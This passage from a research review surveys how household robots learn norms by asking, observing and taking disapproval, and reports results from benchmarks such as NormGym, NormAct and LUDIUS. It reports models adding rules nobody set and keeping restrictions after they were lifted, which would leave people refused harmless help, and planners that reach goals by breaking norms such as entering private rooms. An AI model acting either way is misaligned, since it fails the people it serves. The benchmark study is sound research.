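Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, handle such changes with rules about order and breadth. Each person has a separate record of time-stamped statements. For sensitive matters, everything is forbidden until the person permits it. A later prohibition cancels a permission if it is at least as broad. A prohibition that is narrower than the permission, or only partly overlaps it, removes the cases it covers from the permission, regardless of which came first. Dev's permission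 about laundry therefore survives his earlier, broader ban, but it lapses if he says "stay out of my room" again.

They tested the rules in SocialBot, a dialogue agent that learns whose likes and dislikes it may share with whom. It gave the right reply in all 1,536 artificial dialogues. A proof guarantees that the rules lead to consistent conclusions, so the test mainly shows that the program could read short, regular sentences and apply them. The test covered only one kind of action, sharing preferences. SocialBot also cannot weigh several people's norms against one another, so it could follow Dev as he changed his mind but could not settle the dispute between Ana and Cleo.

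### A robot that asked

*What am I allowed to do here?* (Ayub and Wagner, 2020) describes an early physical robot that learned norms by asking: a Pepper, a wheeled humanoid. Ayub and Wagner drove it to ten locations on a university campus, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. At each one, the robot guessed the kind of place from video, and an experimenter typed the right label. It was right at eight of the ten, counting the times it correctly recognized a place as a new kind.

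The robot then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about whether an action was permitted there. It picked the actions at random from a set of six, which included talking loudly, watching and walking. The experimenter typed answers based on earlier research on norms, so the study did not test how real occupants would reply. Because the robot chose at random, it never asked about 6 of the 30 combinations of action and kind of place, and it asked about some others twice.

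The robot stored a first answer as certain, [1, 1] for yes and [0, 0] for no, although one answer from one person should leave a wide interval. In the first library, the experimenter said that quiet talking was not permitted, and in the second that it was. The interval went from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5], so the robot was less certain after two answers than after one. The first answer also kept more influence than the second, since the new midpoint was 0.25, closer to no than to yes.

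Dempster's rule would have made this worse. If the first answer has a mass of 1 and a later answer contradicts it with a mass of 0.9, the rule discards the conflict and normalises the first answer back to 1. No later answer could change that, and a contrary answer with a mass of 1 would make the rule divide by zero. In a home, the robot could permanently believe an answer that Cleo gave as a joke on its first day.

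### Surveying the community first

A robot that arrives knowing nothing has too much to ask. Malle and colleagues, at Brown University, propose starting with a survey. Their method has four stages:

1. Researchers find out which norms the community applies in the places where the robot will work, using tasks like the two experiments above along with interviews and documents such as manuals. The result is a starting set of norms.
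2. Engineers build those norms into the software that plans the robot's actions.
3. People from the community play a "norm learning game" with the software. It receives a place and a task, proposes a plan, and they correct it.
4. The engineers repeat the second and third stages, first in text and then in virtual reality, until the robot is reliable enough to work among people.

Malle and colleagues distinguish three mistakes that players can correct. The robot may have the wrong context, lack a norm, or have given a norm the wrong strength. In the charger example, a planner might propose walking to Dev's room and opening the door. Cleo could correct the context by replying that his door is shut, add a missing norm by saying that people knock first, or change a norm's strength by saying that letting him sleep matters more than fetching a charger quickly.

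The game is especially useful for prohibitions. In a community that keeps its norms, few people break a prohibition, so the robot has little chance to learn one by watching. In a game it can propose the forbidden action and hear the objection without doing harm. But in 2020 Malle and colleagues wrote that they had not yet fully tested their model, and their examples concern a nurse's assistant. The survey would also need changing for a household. A survey of many homes can supply defaults, such as knocking on closed bedroom doors, but Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev have to supply the rest.

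In a related method, people write the rules themselves. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) applies it to an assistive-care robot called ALMI. People with a stake in the robot began with principles such as human autonomy, looked for signs that the robot could act on, such as a lack of assent, and wrote rules about them. Software then checks the rules for faults, and their writers resolve any it finds. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) adds a language model that explains inconsistent rules in plain English. That would help in a home, where people are unlikely to want to read a formal checker's output.

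### Letting a language model hold the conversation

A language model can ask follow-up questions that no designer wrote in advance. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) presents CLIPR, a method that gives a model sample situations, including kitchen tasks and decisions about where to put objects. The situations include the robot's possible actions but not the right choices. The model questions the user until it judges that it has enough information or reaches a limit on messages, and then it writes rules. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) also uses open-ended dialogue to find out what someone wants a household robot to do, such as move valuables into a safe before a holiday.

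With both methods, the robot learns what one person wants. To learn a household norm, it would have to question several people, compare their answers, and ask whether they expect the same of one another.

Once a rule is in the prompt, current models can follow it even when it goes against custom. Kim and colleagues reversed the household rules in 11 of their simulated episodes. Of the 57 model-episode pairs that passed under the original rules, 56 also passed under the reversed ones. This suggests that the models were using what the household had told them. However, the models received the rules complete and in writing, so the result does not show that a model could have learned them by asking Ana.

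### Choosing what to ask, and whom

An answer is valuable if it would change what the robot does, and more valuable if the situation comes up often. Suppose early vacuuming is worth 2 points and breaking a norm against it costs 10. The robot can ask Ana, who will answer truthfully, but the interruption costs 3 points. With these invented numbers, the value of her answer depends on how likely the robot thinks the norm is:

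| Probability that it is forbidden | Expected score without asking | Expected score with an answer | Mornings until the question pays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.5 (vacuum) | 1.9 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 0 (wait) | 1.2 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0 (wait) | 0.1 | 30 |

In the middle row, asking is not worthwhile for a single morning, but it is for a robot that will stay in the house for years. The main difference between a question meant to teach the robot a norm and a request for permission during a task is that the robot can reuse the norm later, while the permission only has to settle the present case.

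What a robot learns depends on how it words its question. It can learn what people do by asking "Do people here knock at Dev's door?" and what they demand by asking "Would Dev mind if I didn't knock?" If the answer is yes, the most useful follow-up is often about the norm's limits, such as whether it holds when Dev is out. A question like that might have explained the disagreement about vacuuming.

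Questions about belongings usually go to the owner, and questions about Dev's door should go to Dev. If the robot has to ask Ben, it should give his answer less mass. With a mass of 0.9 on Dev's "forbidden" and 0.4 on Ben's "permitted", the combined belief that entry is forbidden is 0.84. For norms that everyone shares, the robot should ask at least two people separately, so that Cleo does not simply agree with her mother.

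The number of possible questions grows quickly. Asking four people about twenty actions in each of eight rooms would take 640 questions, or seven months at three a day. Ayub and Wagner set their limit of three questions per place arbitrarily, to avoid annoying people, and did not measure how many would be too many. A household robot should therefore rely on defaults for most norms and save its questions for cases where it is unsure and the answer will matter often. It also has to choose when to ask. If it knocked on Dev's door at noon to ask whether he minds being woken, it would break the norm it was asking about, so it should text him instead.

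## Learning norms from behaviour and disapproval

A household robot can ask only a few questions a day, but it can watch people all day and infer norms from what they do, avoid and object to. Objections are the strongest evidence of the three, but also the rarest in a household that follows its norms.

### Bayesian rule induction

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, describe simulated agents that learn rules by watching others. The method has four steps:

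1. List the candidate rules. Software combines terms from a fixed vocabulary into possible prohibitions and obligations. A prohibition names an action and a result it must not have, such as moving onto someone else's land where apples grow. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline, so a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used 68 candidates.
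2. Give each candidate a prior probability, which is low for a newcomer.
3. Work out a likelihood. The newcomer assumes that everyone else pursues their own goals while keeping to one shared set of rules. For each candidate, it plans what someone who knew the rule would do, which gives every action a value Q. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q), so actions that break the rule are improbable if the rule exists.
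4. Update each candidate after every observed action, with the same Bayesian arithmetic as in the earlier example of Dev's door.

The newcomer updates each candidate as if it were the only rule, because 68 candidates can combine in about 3 × 10²⁰ ways.

Suppose the candidate rule is that nobody enters the study in the evening. In this invented example, its prior probability is 0.1. An evening without entry has a probability of 0.98 if the rule exists and 0.8 if it does not. After ten such evenings, the robot goes in and someone reproaches it. The probability of a reproach is 0.5 if the rule exists and 0.02 if it does not.

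| Evidence so far | Latest evidence multiplies the odds by | Probability of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.10 |
| One evening without entry | 1.225 | 0.12 |
| Ten evenings without entry | 7.6 (all ten together) | 0.46 |
| Ten evenings, then a reproach | 25 | 0.95 |

The quiet evenings are weak evidence for the rule because the study would usually be empty even without it. People seldom object to what their household allows, so the reproach is as strong evidence as about 16 more quiet evenings. It would be weaker evidence if Ben snapped at the robot whenever he was tired. If one entry in five brought a reproach even without the rule, the probability of the rule would rise only to 0.68.

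In their main test, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put a newcomer among three experienced agents who gathered apples beside a river and followed five rules. The newcomer counted as accepting a rule if it gave the rule a probability of at least 0.95. After 300 steps, it had accepted 83% of the real rules on average, whereas methods that learn habits by trial and error can need millions of steps. But only 32% of the rules it accepted were real, down from 47% a quarter of the way through. When the experienced agents followed just one rule, only 6% of the rules the newcomer accepted were real.

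One false rule forbade moving when the river was more than 55% dirty. The river never got that dirty because the cleaner kept cleaning it, so nobody moved in that state. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". Because Ben always empties the kitchen bin before it overflows, a robot could similarly conclude that nobody may cook while the bin is overflowing.

The newcomer also tended to miss a real rule, that the farmer must pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the newcomer's average confidence in the rule reached only 0.4. A robot could likewise miss the duty to wipe the hob if it saw nobody do it.

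### Learning from disapproval

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that a sanction gives both evidence of a norm and a motive to comply, though their experiments had no sanctions. A household robot mainly needs the evidence, since its designer can supply the motive. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues built simulated agents that see every sanction in their group and train a classifier to label behaviour as approved or disapproved. The agents are also motivated to punish as the group does, which few families would want in a robot.

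*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) points out that learning only from sanctions works badly where people mostly comply, so its method observes compliant agents instead. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, in *A Bayesian approach to norm identification* (2016), use both compliance and violations, and report better results than earlier methods that relied on only one. Using both seems clearly right for a home, since ignoring either compliance or disapproval would waste evidence.

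After a reproach, the robot still has to work out what it did wrong. If Ana says "not now!" when it enters the study with the vacuum running, she may object to the entry, the noise or the interruption. The robot should treat her reproach as some evidence for each of the three possible rules until it learns more that distinguishes them. People also seem to look for the reason behind feedback. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning* (2024) modelled how participants learned from a teacher's feedback when to accept or reject a proposed split. A model in which participants inferred the teacher's preferences fitted their choices better than one in which they learned a separate value for each response to each offer.

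Milder disapproval is harder to detect. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) used a neck-mounted camera to record people's facial reactions to robot errors. Their detector outperformed standard video-based methods and generalised especially well within one person's data. A home robot sees the same few faces every day, which should help, but Dev is unlikely to wear such a camera. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) reports that detecting errors from people's reactions works less well when the robot's error is a breach of a social norm.

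### Explaining a detour

Avoidance is stronger evidence of a norm when it inconveniences people. People lose nothing by staying out of a study they don't need, but if the quickest way to the garden ran through the study and Ana walked round by the hall, a norm against entering it could explain her detour.

Inverse constraint learning looks for the forbidden places or actions that best explain such behaviour. In the version by Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the robot already knows where people are going and what each route costs them. It assumes that people usually take cheap routes but sometimes don't:

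P(route) = exp(−cost of route) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(−cost) over all the routes allowed. Forbidding a place removes the routes through it, which makes the remaining ones more probable. The best constraint removes as much probability as possible without removing any route that someone took. With invented costs for Ana's walk to the garden, the probabilities are:

| Route | Cost | Nothing forbidden | Study forbidden |
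|---|---|---|---|
| Through the study | 2 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Round by the hall | 4 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Through the cellar | 7 | 0.006 | 0.05 |

Ana is about eight times as likely to choose the hall if the study is forbidden as if it isn't, so one detour provides slightly more evidence than ten quiet evenings. Her choice provides almost no evidence that the cellar is forbidden, because she would hardly ever have gone that way even without a rule.

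The method needs a limit, because the constraint that best fits the observed behaviour would forbid everything that nobody did. Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time and stop when the next one barely improves the match between predicted and observed routes. They tested this on the paths of 16 volunteers who walked round an obstacle on the floor. The method found the obstacle, but it also marked three clear patches of floor as forbidden.

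The volunteers were avoiding a physical object, which the method treats the same way as avoiding something prohibited. It can find where people don't go, but it can't tell whether the reason is a norm, wet paint or a pile of boxes. According to *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), models of how people interpret one another's actions usually explain a detour by assuming that the other route was harder. A robot that misjudges how hard each route is will therefore infer rules that don't exist to explain the detour.

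The method also requires that no demonstration break the constraint. If Ben cuts through the study once because it is raining, the robot can no longer infer that the study is forbidden. Bayesian rule induction is less sensitive to such exceptions. In the earlier example, an evening with an entry has a probability of 0.02 under the rule and 0.2 without it, so observing one divides the odds in favour of the rule by ten but leaves the rule possible. With either method, the robot would need to compare several people's behaviour to tell whether the rule was the household's or only Ana's.

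### Inferring wishes from the state of a room

A robot can learn something about a household's preferences before it has watched anyone. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a fragile vase stands unbroken beside a busy route, people have probably been taking care not to knock it over.

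Their algorithm considers different sets of wishes that a person might have. For each set, it simulates the pasts that could have led to the room as it is now and adds up their probabilities. It then chooses the wishes that make the present state most likely. Shah and colleagues tested it in small grid worlds where the instructions left something out:

- When told only to reach a door, the robot walked around a vase and a moving toy train.
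- When given no task, it saw two apples in a basket and began picking more.
- When one of two batteries was missing and the train was still running, it inferred that the battery had gone into the train and later put in the other one. Two methods that penalised side effects failed to do this when nobody had asked for the train to keep running.
- When the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken, it broke the vase.

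In the last case, the person would have left the vase intact whether or not they cared about it. The robot avoided that vase too once it considered that the person might have started anywhere in the room. When the robot overestimated how long people had lived there, it still inferred what to avoid almost as well. It did worse at inferring tasks, because collecting only two apples in a long time suggests that nobody much wants apples.

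Shah and colleagues gave the algorithm hand-written features and full knowledge of how each world worked, neither of which a robot has in a real home. The results also concern wishes rather than norms. A robot can infer from a row of shoes by Ana's front door that someone probably wants them there, but not whether anyone would object to a pair in the hall. Shah and colleagues also doubt that a robot should take on tasks it has inferred. For example, a robot that found Ana's jigsaw half finished should not complete it.

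### NormGym

Language models offer another way to learn from behaviour, since they can watch events and write down the rule in words. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested how well they do this with 50 norms that are deliberately arbitrary, so that a model cannot simply recall them from its training. The norms belong to four families:

| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
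| Access | 12 | Leave only by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Never move on two turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | Queue in a zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | No more than one agent in the marked zone |

The model controls a newcomer in a simulated café with six to ten agents, including the newcomer. The newcomer has its own tasks, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Agents can physically break the norm, but a red X immediately marks any that do. One of the other agents ignores the norm when planning, so the newcomer can see sanctions as well as compliance. At each of 200 steps, the model chooses a move and writes down its current belief about the norm.

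Li and colleagues then froze the final belief and tested it in three new episodes in the café and three in a different building. They arranged each test so the shortest route would break the norm. Joint success means the newcomer finished its whole task without any violations. Task success is the share of its goals it reached.

| Newcomer | Joint success, café | Joint success, new building | Task success, café |
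|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.3% | 0.6% | 38.3% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

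GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well when it was told the norm, so its main difficulty was learning the norm rather than following it. The human figure is less informative because it covers 25 of the norms and takes the best result from about four people on each. An average person may do considerably worse.

Li and colleagues also trained a conventional reinforcement-learning agent separately on each norm for a million steps. The better version of this agent reached 12.7% in the café and 2% elsewhere.

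The models had difficulty with different types of norm. In the café, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.7% of coordination episodes and 30.3% of allocation episodes, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 20.8% and 48.5%, respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro never succeeded with a procedure norm.

The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents must not move within six cells of anyone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, it saw other agents make 173 such moves without a sanction, but it dropped the belief only when its own move was sanctioned. Suppose, for illustration, that each of those 173 moves would have been 5% less likely if the rule existed. A Bayesian learner would then have divided the odds that the rule existed by about 7,000.

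The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly for about 50 steps and then levelled off, although violations continued. The models also added rules that did not exist. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% were spurious and another 29% repeated its instructions. An extra rule lowers joint success only if it interferes with the task or leads to a violation, so the scores only partly reflect this failure. A home robot with this problem would keep refusing to do things nobody minded.

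Fine-tuning helped only a little. A small model's success rate on norms excluded from its training rose from 0% to at most 13.7%, and the model still learned almost nothing from others' behaviour.

Homes are easier than NormGym in that most of their norms are familiar, so a model can guess many of them. But they are also harder because nobody marks violations with a red X, and feedback may come late. For example, Ana may mention at breakfast that she heard the robot in the study, after it has done many other things.

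### Habits, silence and rules meant for people

In the study example, the robot considered only two explanations, a rule or nothing in particular. Suppose it adds a third, that the study is too cold to sit in after dark. We can give the rule an invented prior of 0.1 and the cold 0.2, and assume that under either one, the probability of an evening without entry is 0.98. After ten quiet evenings, the probability of the rule is 0.26 instead of 0.46. More quiet evenings can never raise it above one third, because both explanations predict them equally well and the cold started out twice as likely. A reproach would then raise the probability of the rule from 0.26 to 0.90, since people would have little reason to scold a robot for entering a room that was merely cold.

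Li and colleagues tested whether a shared habit would mislead GPT-5.6 Sol. For eight norms that the model had learned perfectly, they gave all the other agents a harmless habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six of the norms. On one of the other two, it treated the pauses as a convention about queueing and giving way, and missed the norm about which door to use. Young children make this mistake too. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) cites a study in which three-year-olds inferred a social norm from a single action.

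Robots could also mislead one another. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three newcomer agents together with no established rules, the agents converged on shared rules, many of which served no purpose. In a household with two robots, neither should count the other's behaviour as evidence of what the family expects.

Violations that nobody punishes cause the opposite error. If the robot enters the study after ten quiet evenings and hears nothing, its estimate of the probability that the rule exists falls from 0.46 to 0.30. That is reasonable if someone saw the robot and would have complained half the time. The robot should not change its estimate if the house was empty, and should hardly change it if Ana saw the robot but was too polite to complain. Some people also fail to notice violations, and *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* describes earlier research in which users did not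 perceive a robot's deliberate norm violations as violations.

A robot can't tell from watching people whether a norm applies to robots. A rule that keeps everyone, including the robot, out of the study in the evening predicts the same behaviour from Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev as a rule that keeps out only people. The family may even be staying out so that the robot can clean. The same is true of permissions, since Ben may walk into Cleo's room to wake her for school without wanting the robot to do it. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulations, norms tied to a role were harder to learn, because newcomers had only one or two agents in each role to watch. A household's only robot has no other robots to watch, so it has to ask which norms apply to it.

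### The cost of learning by breaking rules

In the study example, the entry that led to the reproach should have been accidental. Entering deliberately to see what would happen would have taught the robot little on average. If the probability that the rule exists is 0.46, the chance of a reproach is about 24%. The other 76% of the time, the robot would hear nothing and still be unsure. It would also be breaking a real rule in almost half of all such experiments.

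NormGym deducts 20 points for a violation and then resets for the next episode. In a home, the robot may have woken Dev after a night shift or seen something Cleo wanted to keep private, and an apology can't undo either. The family may also stop trusting the robot well before it has learned the rule.

Two ways of acting on uncertain rules that suit a simulation are therefore unsafe here. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents either follow only rules whose probability passes a threshold, or draw a set of rules at random according to their probabilities and follow those for a while. With a threshold of 0.95, the robot would treat the study as open after ten quiet evenings. With random draws, it would ignore the rule about half the time. If the robot stays out when in doubt, as at Dev's door, it can still learn from reproaches to visitors and can ask Ana about the study at breakfast.

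## Using what pretrained models know about norms, and testing whether they act on it

Unlike the arbitrary norms in NormGym, most household norms are familiar to a model pretrained on text and images, because that data includes many descriptions of people knocking on doors, returning what they borrow and keeping quiet at night. Most recent systems therefore start from a language model or a VLM. The robot can then apply common norms on its first day without asking hundreds of questions, and nobody has to build a vocabulary of actions and places first. The robot can't learn from pretraining what is particular to one home, such as that Dev works nights.

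A robot can also have knowledge of a norm and not use it. When Ben asks for the charger, the robot might enter his closed bedroom without knocking for any of three reasons. Its planner might lack the knowledge that people knock at closed bedroom doors. It might have that knowledge but plan a route to the desk without taking the closed door into account. Or it might recognize that the norm applies and still enter, because that gets the charger. Asking a model whether it is rude to enter a closed bedroom tests only its knowledge, because the question already mentions the closed door.

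### Tests of knowledge and judgment

*NormBank* (2023) is a collection of more than 150,000 norms for particular situations. Each entry labels a behaviour in a setting as "taboo", "expected" or "normal". Many entries also have constraints, so further details of the situation can change the label. For instance, playing music in a kitchen might be normal, but taboo when a baby is asleep next door. Human evaluators confirmed that models trained on *NormBank* could reliably infer new norms of this kind. The paper has no data on how quickly the entries go out of date.

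*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests models' judgment with 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 first-person videos. For each question, a model picks the most appropriate next action from five options, then the best justification for it, and also marks every option that would be sensible. The questions are hard because norms conflict. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, so keeping a safe distance conflicts with helping. Language models drafted the options, and two people checked each question.

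The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both the action and the justification right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Without the video it scored 22.1%, slightly worse than always choosing the same option, so the questions depend on the scene. Rezaei and colleagues attribute more than 70% of the models' errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25% to perception. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably score higher.

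Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can think of the acceptable action by itself, because a multiple-choice question lists that action as an option. A robot sent for a charger, for example, has to think of knocking without being prompted.

### Leaving the rule out of the instruction

Zhao and colleagues designed NormAct, published in June 2026, to test this. It has 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. In every scene, the planner can reach its goal either by following a norm or by breaking it, and the instruction mentions only the goal. The planner gets a first-person image, in which the evidence for the norm is visible, and a second image with the objects numbered. It answers with a sequence of actions chosen from a set of 18, such as knocking, speaking to someone or picking something up. It has up to three rounds and gets a new image after each.

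Each plan gets one score for reaching the goal and another for following the norm throughout. The scores depend only on actions, so a planner that writes about respecting privacy and then enters the bedroom has broken the norm.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted every scene with three levels of guidance. At the first level, they received only the goal. The second added a general reminder, such as to follow traffic rules, and the third stated the exact rule, such as to use the crosswalk. Each level had 1,650 trials.

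With no guidance, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and kept the norm in 24.7%. They did both in 20.3%. In 779 trials, nearly half, they reached the goal by breaking the norm. The table gives the results for six tasks that matter in a home, with all figures in percent:

| Task | No guidance: norm kept | No guidance: joint success | Reminder: norm kept | Reminder: joint success | Rule stated: norm kept | Rule stated: joint success |
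|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying out of private rooms | 0.7 | 0.7 | 16.7 | 6.0 | 71.3 | 47.3 |
| Leaving others' belongings alone | 56.0 | 34.0 | 93.3 | 60.7 | 100.0 | 59.3 |
| Not interrupting a conversation | 68.7 | 56.0 | 74.0 | 54.0 | 92.7 | 42.7 |
| Putting a shared mop back | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Washing a used bowl | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.7 | 36.7 |
| Turning off taps | 21.3 | 16.7 | 56.7 | 34.7 | 53.3 | 38.7 |
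| All eleven tasks | 24.7 | 20.3 | 43.9 | 34.5 | 63.8 | 50.6 |

Stating the rule greatly improved compliance overall, so the planners could often keep norms they had ignored without it. But it made them less useful in the interruption task, where the planner is lost and should ask directions from someone who is not already in a conversation. Compliance rose from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which the planner both kept the norm and completed the task fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. In half of all trials with the rule stated, the planner kept the norm but failed at the task, usually because it did not ask anyone for directions.

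The perfect score for belongings has a similar explanation. In this scenario, the planner is thirsty at a friend's house, and its goal is to ask the friend for a drink. It follows the norm as long as it never picks anything up, so a robot that stood still would score 100%. When the rule was stated, about two in five planners took nothing but also failed to ask for a drink.

The scoring for private rooms is strict in a different way. A friend asks the planner to help find his ball, which is in someone's bedroom with the door open. The planner should report where the ball is without going in or picking anything up. The stated rule only forbids entering without permission, but the scoring counts entering as a violation even with permission. A guest might also take the friend's request as an invitation to fetch the ball. For both reasons, the 0.7% figure probably overstates how badly planners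 misjudge private rooms. The 50 scenes are variations on one situation, and separate benchmarks test privacy more broadly.

Without guidance, compliance was 0% for returning a mop after cleaning and for washing a bowl after eating. Both norms require an extra action after the planner has reached its goal, when it may have stopped planning. Ana's family would notice these failures every day. They might not share the benchmark's norm about the bowl, though, since many households leave dishes until the evening.

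Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to sort the failures by cause. Failures to recognise the norm fell from 47.3% of trials with no guidance to 12.5% with the rule stated, while cases of the planner sacrificing either the goal or the norm rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. These labels are approximate. A person who could see the model's labels agreed with 97 of 120.

### What a planner needs to be told

A planner that ignores a norm may lack the norm or may have overlooked the facts that make it relevant. To separate these explanations, Zhao and colleagues kept Gemini 3 Pro as the planner and varied what they told it. The last column is the share of successful plans that also kept the norm, which is joint success divided by the share that reached the goal. All figures are percentages:

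| Added to the goal | Goal reached | Norm kept | Joint success | Norm kept when goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 | 25 |
| General reminder | 78.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 55 |
| Exact rule | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 | 80 |
| Description of the scene | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 | 74 |
| Five norms retrieved from *NormBank* | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 | 28 |
| Cue from NormPredictor | 74.2 | 50.2 | 46.0 | 62 |

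People wrote the scene descriptions, which were meant to give relevant facts without stating the rule. The description for the tap task, for example, mentions that water is running. These descriptions raised compliance almost as much as stating the rule did. In the retrieval condition, software searched *NormBank* using the instruction, the location and the visible objects, and gave the planner the five best matches, but this hardly helped.

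Most likely, the planner already had the norms in some form but failed to pick out the facts that made them apply. It already had an image of the running tap, but it acted on the tap only when someone described it in words.

The experiment doesn't separate knowledge from noticing as cleanly as the scores suggest. The descriptions mention little besides what matters for the norm, so they also hint that the planner should act on the norm. The description for private rooms even tells the planner to consider whether it should enter even though the door is open. Nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms were relevant, which weakens the retrieval result. Retrieval can help when the material matches the situation better. Rezaei and colleagues improved models' scores by 10% on new EgoNormia questions by retrieving from their own collection, although that test was multiple choice.

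General reminders more than doubled Gemini's joint success, and Ana could put one in the prompt permanently. But in the experiment, each scene came with the reminder that suited it. A household robot's prompt would need reminders about privacy, noise, borrowing and everything else at once, and this experiment does not show whether a long list would work as well.

### NormPredictor

NormPredictor, a small VLM, automates the description. It uses the image and the goal to write the planner a short note on which details of the scene matter and which norm those details suggest. In one training example, someone is lost on a waterfront path where two people are talking and a third stands alone. The note suggests either waiting or asking the person who is alone.

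Zhao and colleagues trained it on 1,100 computer-generated images, 100 for each of the eleven tasks. GPT-5.4 wrote the example notes after being given the correct norm, and people screened them. None of the images came from the test scenes.

With these notes, Gemini's joint success rose from 19.5% to 46.0%. The notes included the right norm in 67.3% of scenes, but a planner can evidently fail when given the right norm and succeed without it. For private rooms, the notes included the right norm in 94% of scenes, yet joint success was only 16%. For belongings, they included it in 40%, and joint success was 64%.

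NormPredictor was trained and tested on the same eleven kinds of task, so it only had to recognise which of eleven familiar norms applied. The results don't show how it would handle a norm it hadn't seen. When it received the goal without the image, about half of the gain in compliance remained, presumably because the goal alone often revealed the kind of task. But joint success fell to 15.8%, below the score with no note. NormPredictor therefore needed the image to produce notes that helped the planner both follow the norm and finish the task.

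### Supplying the rule

Kim and colleagues published LUDIUS in November 2026. All five authors list LUDO robotics as an affiliation, and two also list the game company KRAFTON. They also evaluated their own model, which they had trained partly on a life-simulation game and partly on episodes from the benchmark's simulator. Its overall success rate rose from 26.8% to 52.9%, but they say this gain is not evidence of better social reasoning outside the benchmark. The model still scored well below the newer frontier models.

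LUDIUS follows each household through a simulated week, so a remark on Tuesday can matter on Thursday. It has 750 scored episodes and another 210 that only provide background. The model receives a panorama from the robot's head and the residents' speech. It can make the robot walk, knock, carry things and operate devices, and it can look up what the robot heard earlier. Residents react to what the robot does.

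The prompt includes the household's rules throughout the week. To pass a test of norm compliance, the robot must follow the rule and still do what the resident asked, so refusing or doing nothing fails. One rule bans using speakers between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. When someone asks for the news at 11:10 p.m., the robot should turn on the television with captions and no sound. Another rule forbids handling a glass carafe, so the robot should use the plastic jug when someone asks for water.

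In the 100 episodes about context-specific norms, the newer frontier models passed 77% to 87%, and GPT-4o passed 37%. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3, passed 72%. With only 100 episodes, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the ranking of the leading models is unreliable.

Many of the remaining failures are more complicated than breaking a rule. In one episode, Emma wants something filling before an exam. A household rule says that nobody eats seaweed soup before an exam, and Grandma has said that the rice cakes from a ceremony, which were previously off limits, can now be shared. In all four failed runs that Kim and colleagues describe, the robot advised against the soup, but Emma never got the rice cakes. Two of the models still withheld the ceremony food because they kept applying the restriction after Grandma had lifted it.

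Kim and colleagues reversed the rules in 11 episodes. For example, children now came before elders, and the robot had to hand over an object with one hand instead of both. Seven models attempted these episodes, which makes 77 combinations of model and episode. The analysis covers only the 57 in which the model had passed under the original rule, and in 56 of those it also passed under the reversed rule. In the single failure, Gemini 4 Argon used up its budget by searching its memory repeatedly, so it did not clearly fall back on custom. The result is strong evidence that models which can follow a written rule will also follow an unusual one, but it gives no information about the 20 combinations that the analysis left out.

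### Why the two sets of scores are not comparable

It would be easy to read the rise from 24.7% in June to 87% in November as rapid progress. The two benchmarks differ in almost every respect:

| | NormAct | LUDIUS, context-specific norms |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Withheld, hinted at or stated | Always stated |
| Score quoted | Norm kept | Norm kept and request carried out |
| Models | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro | Newer frontier models and GPT-4o |
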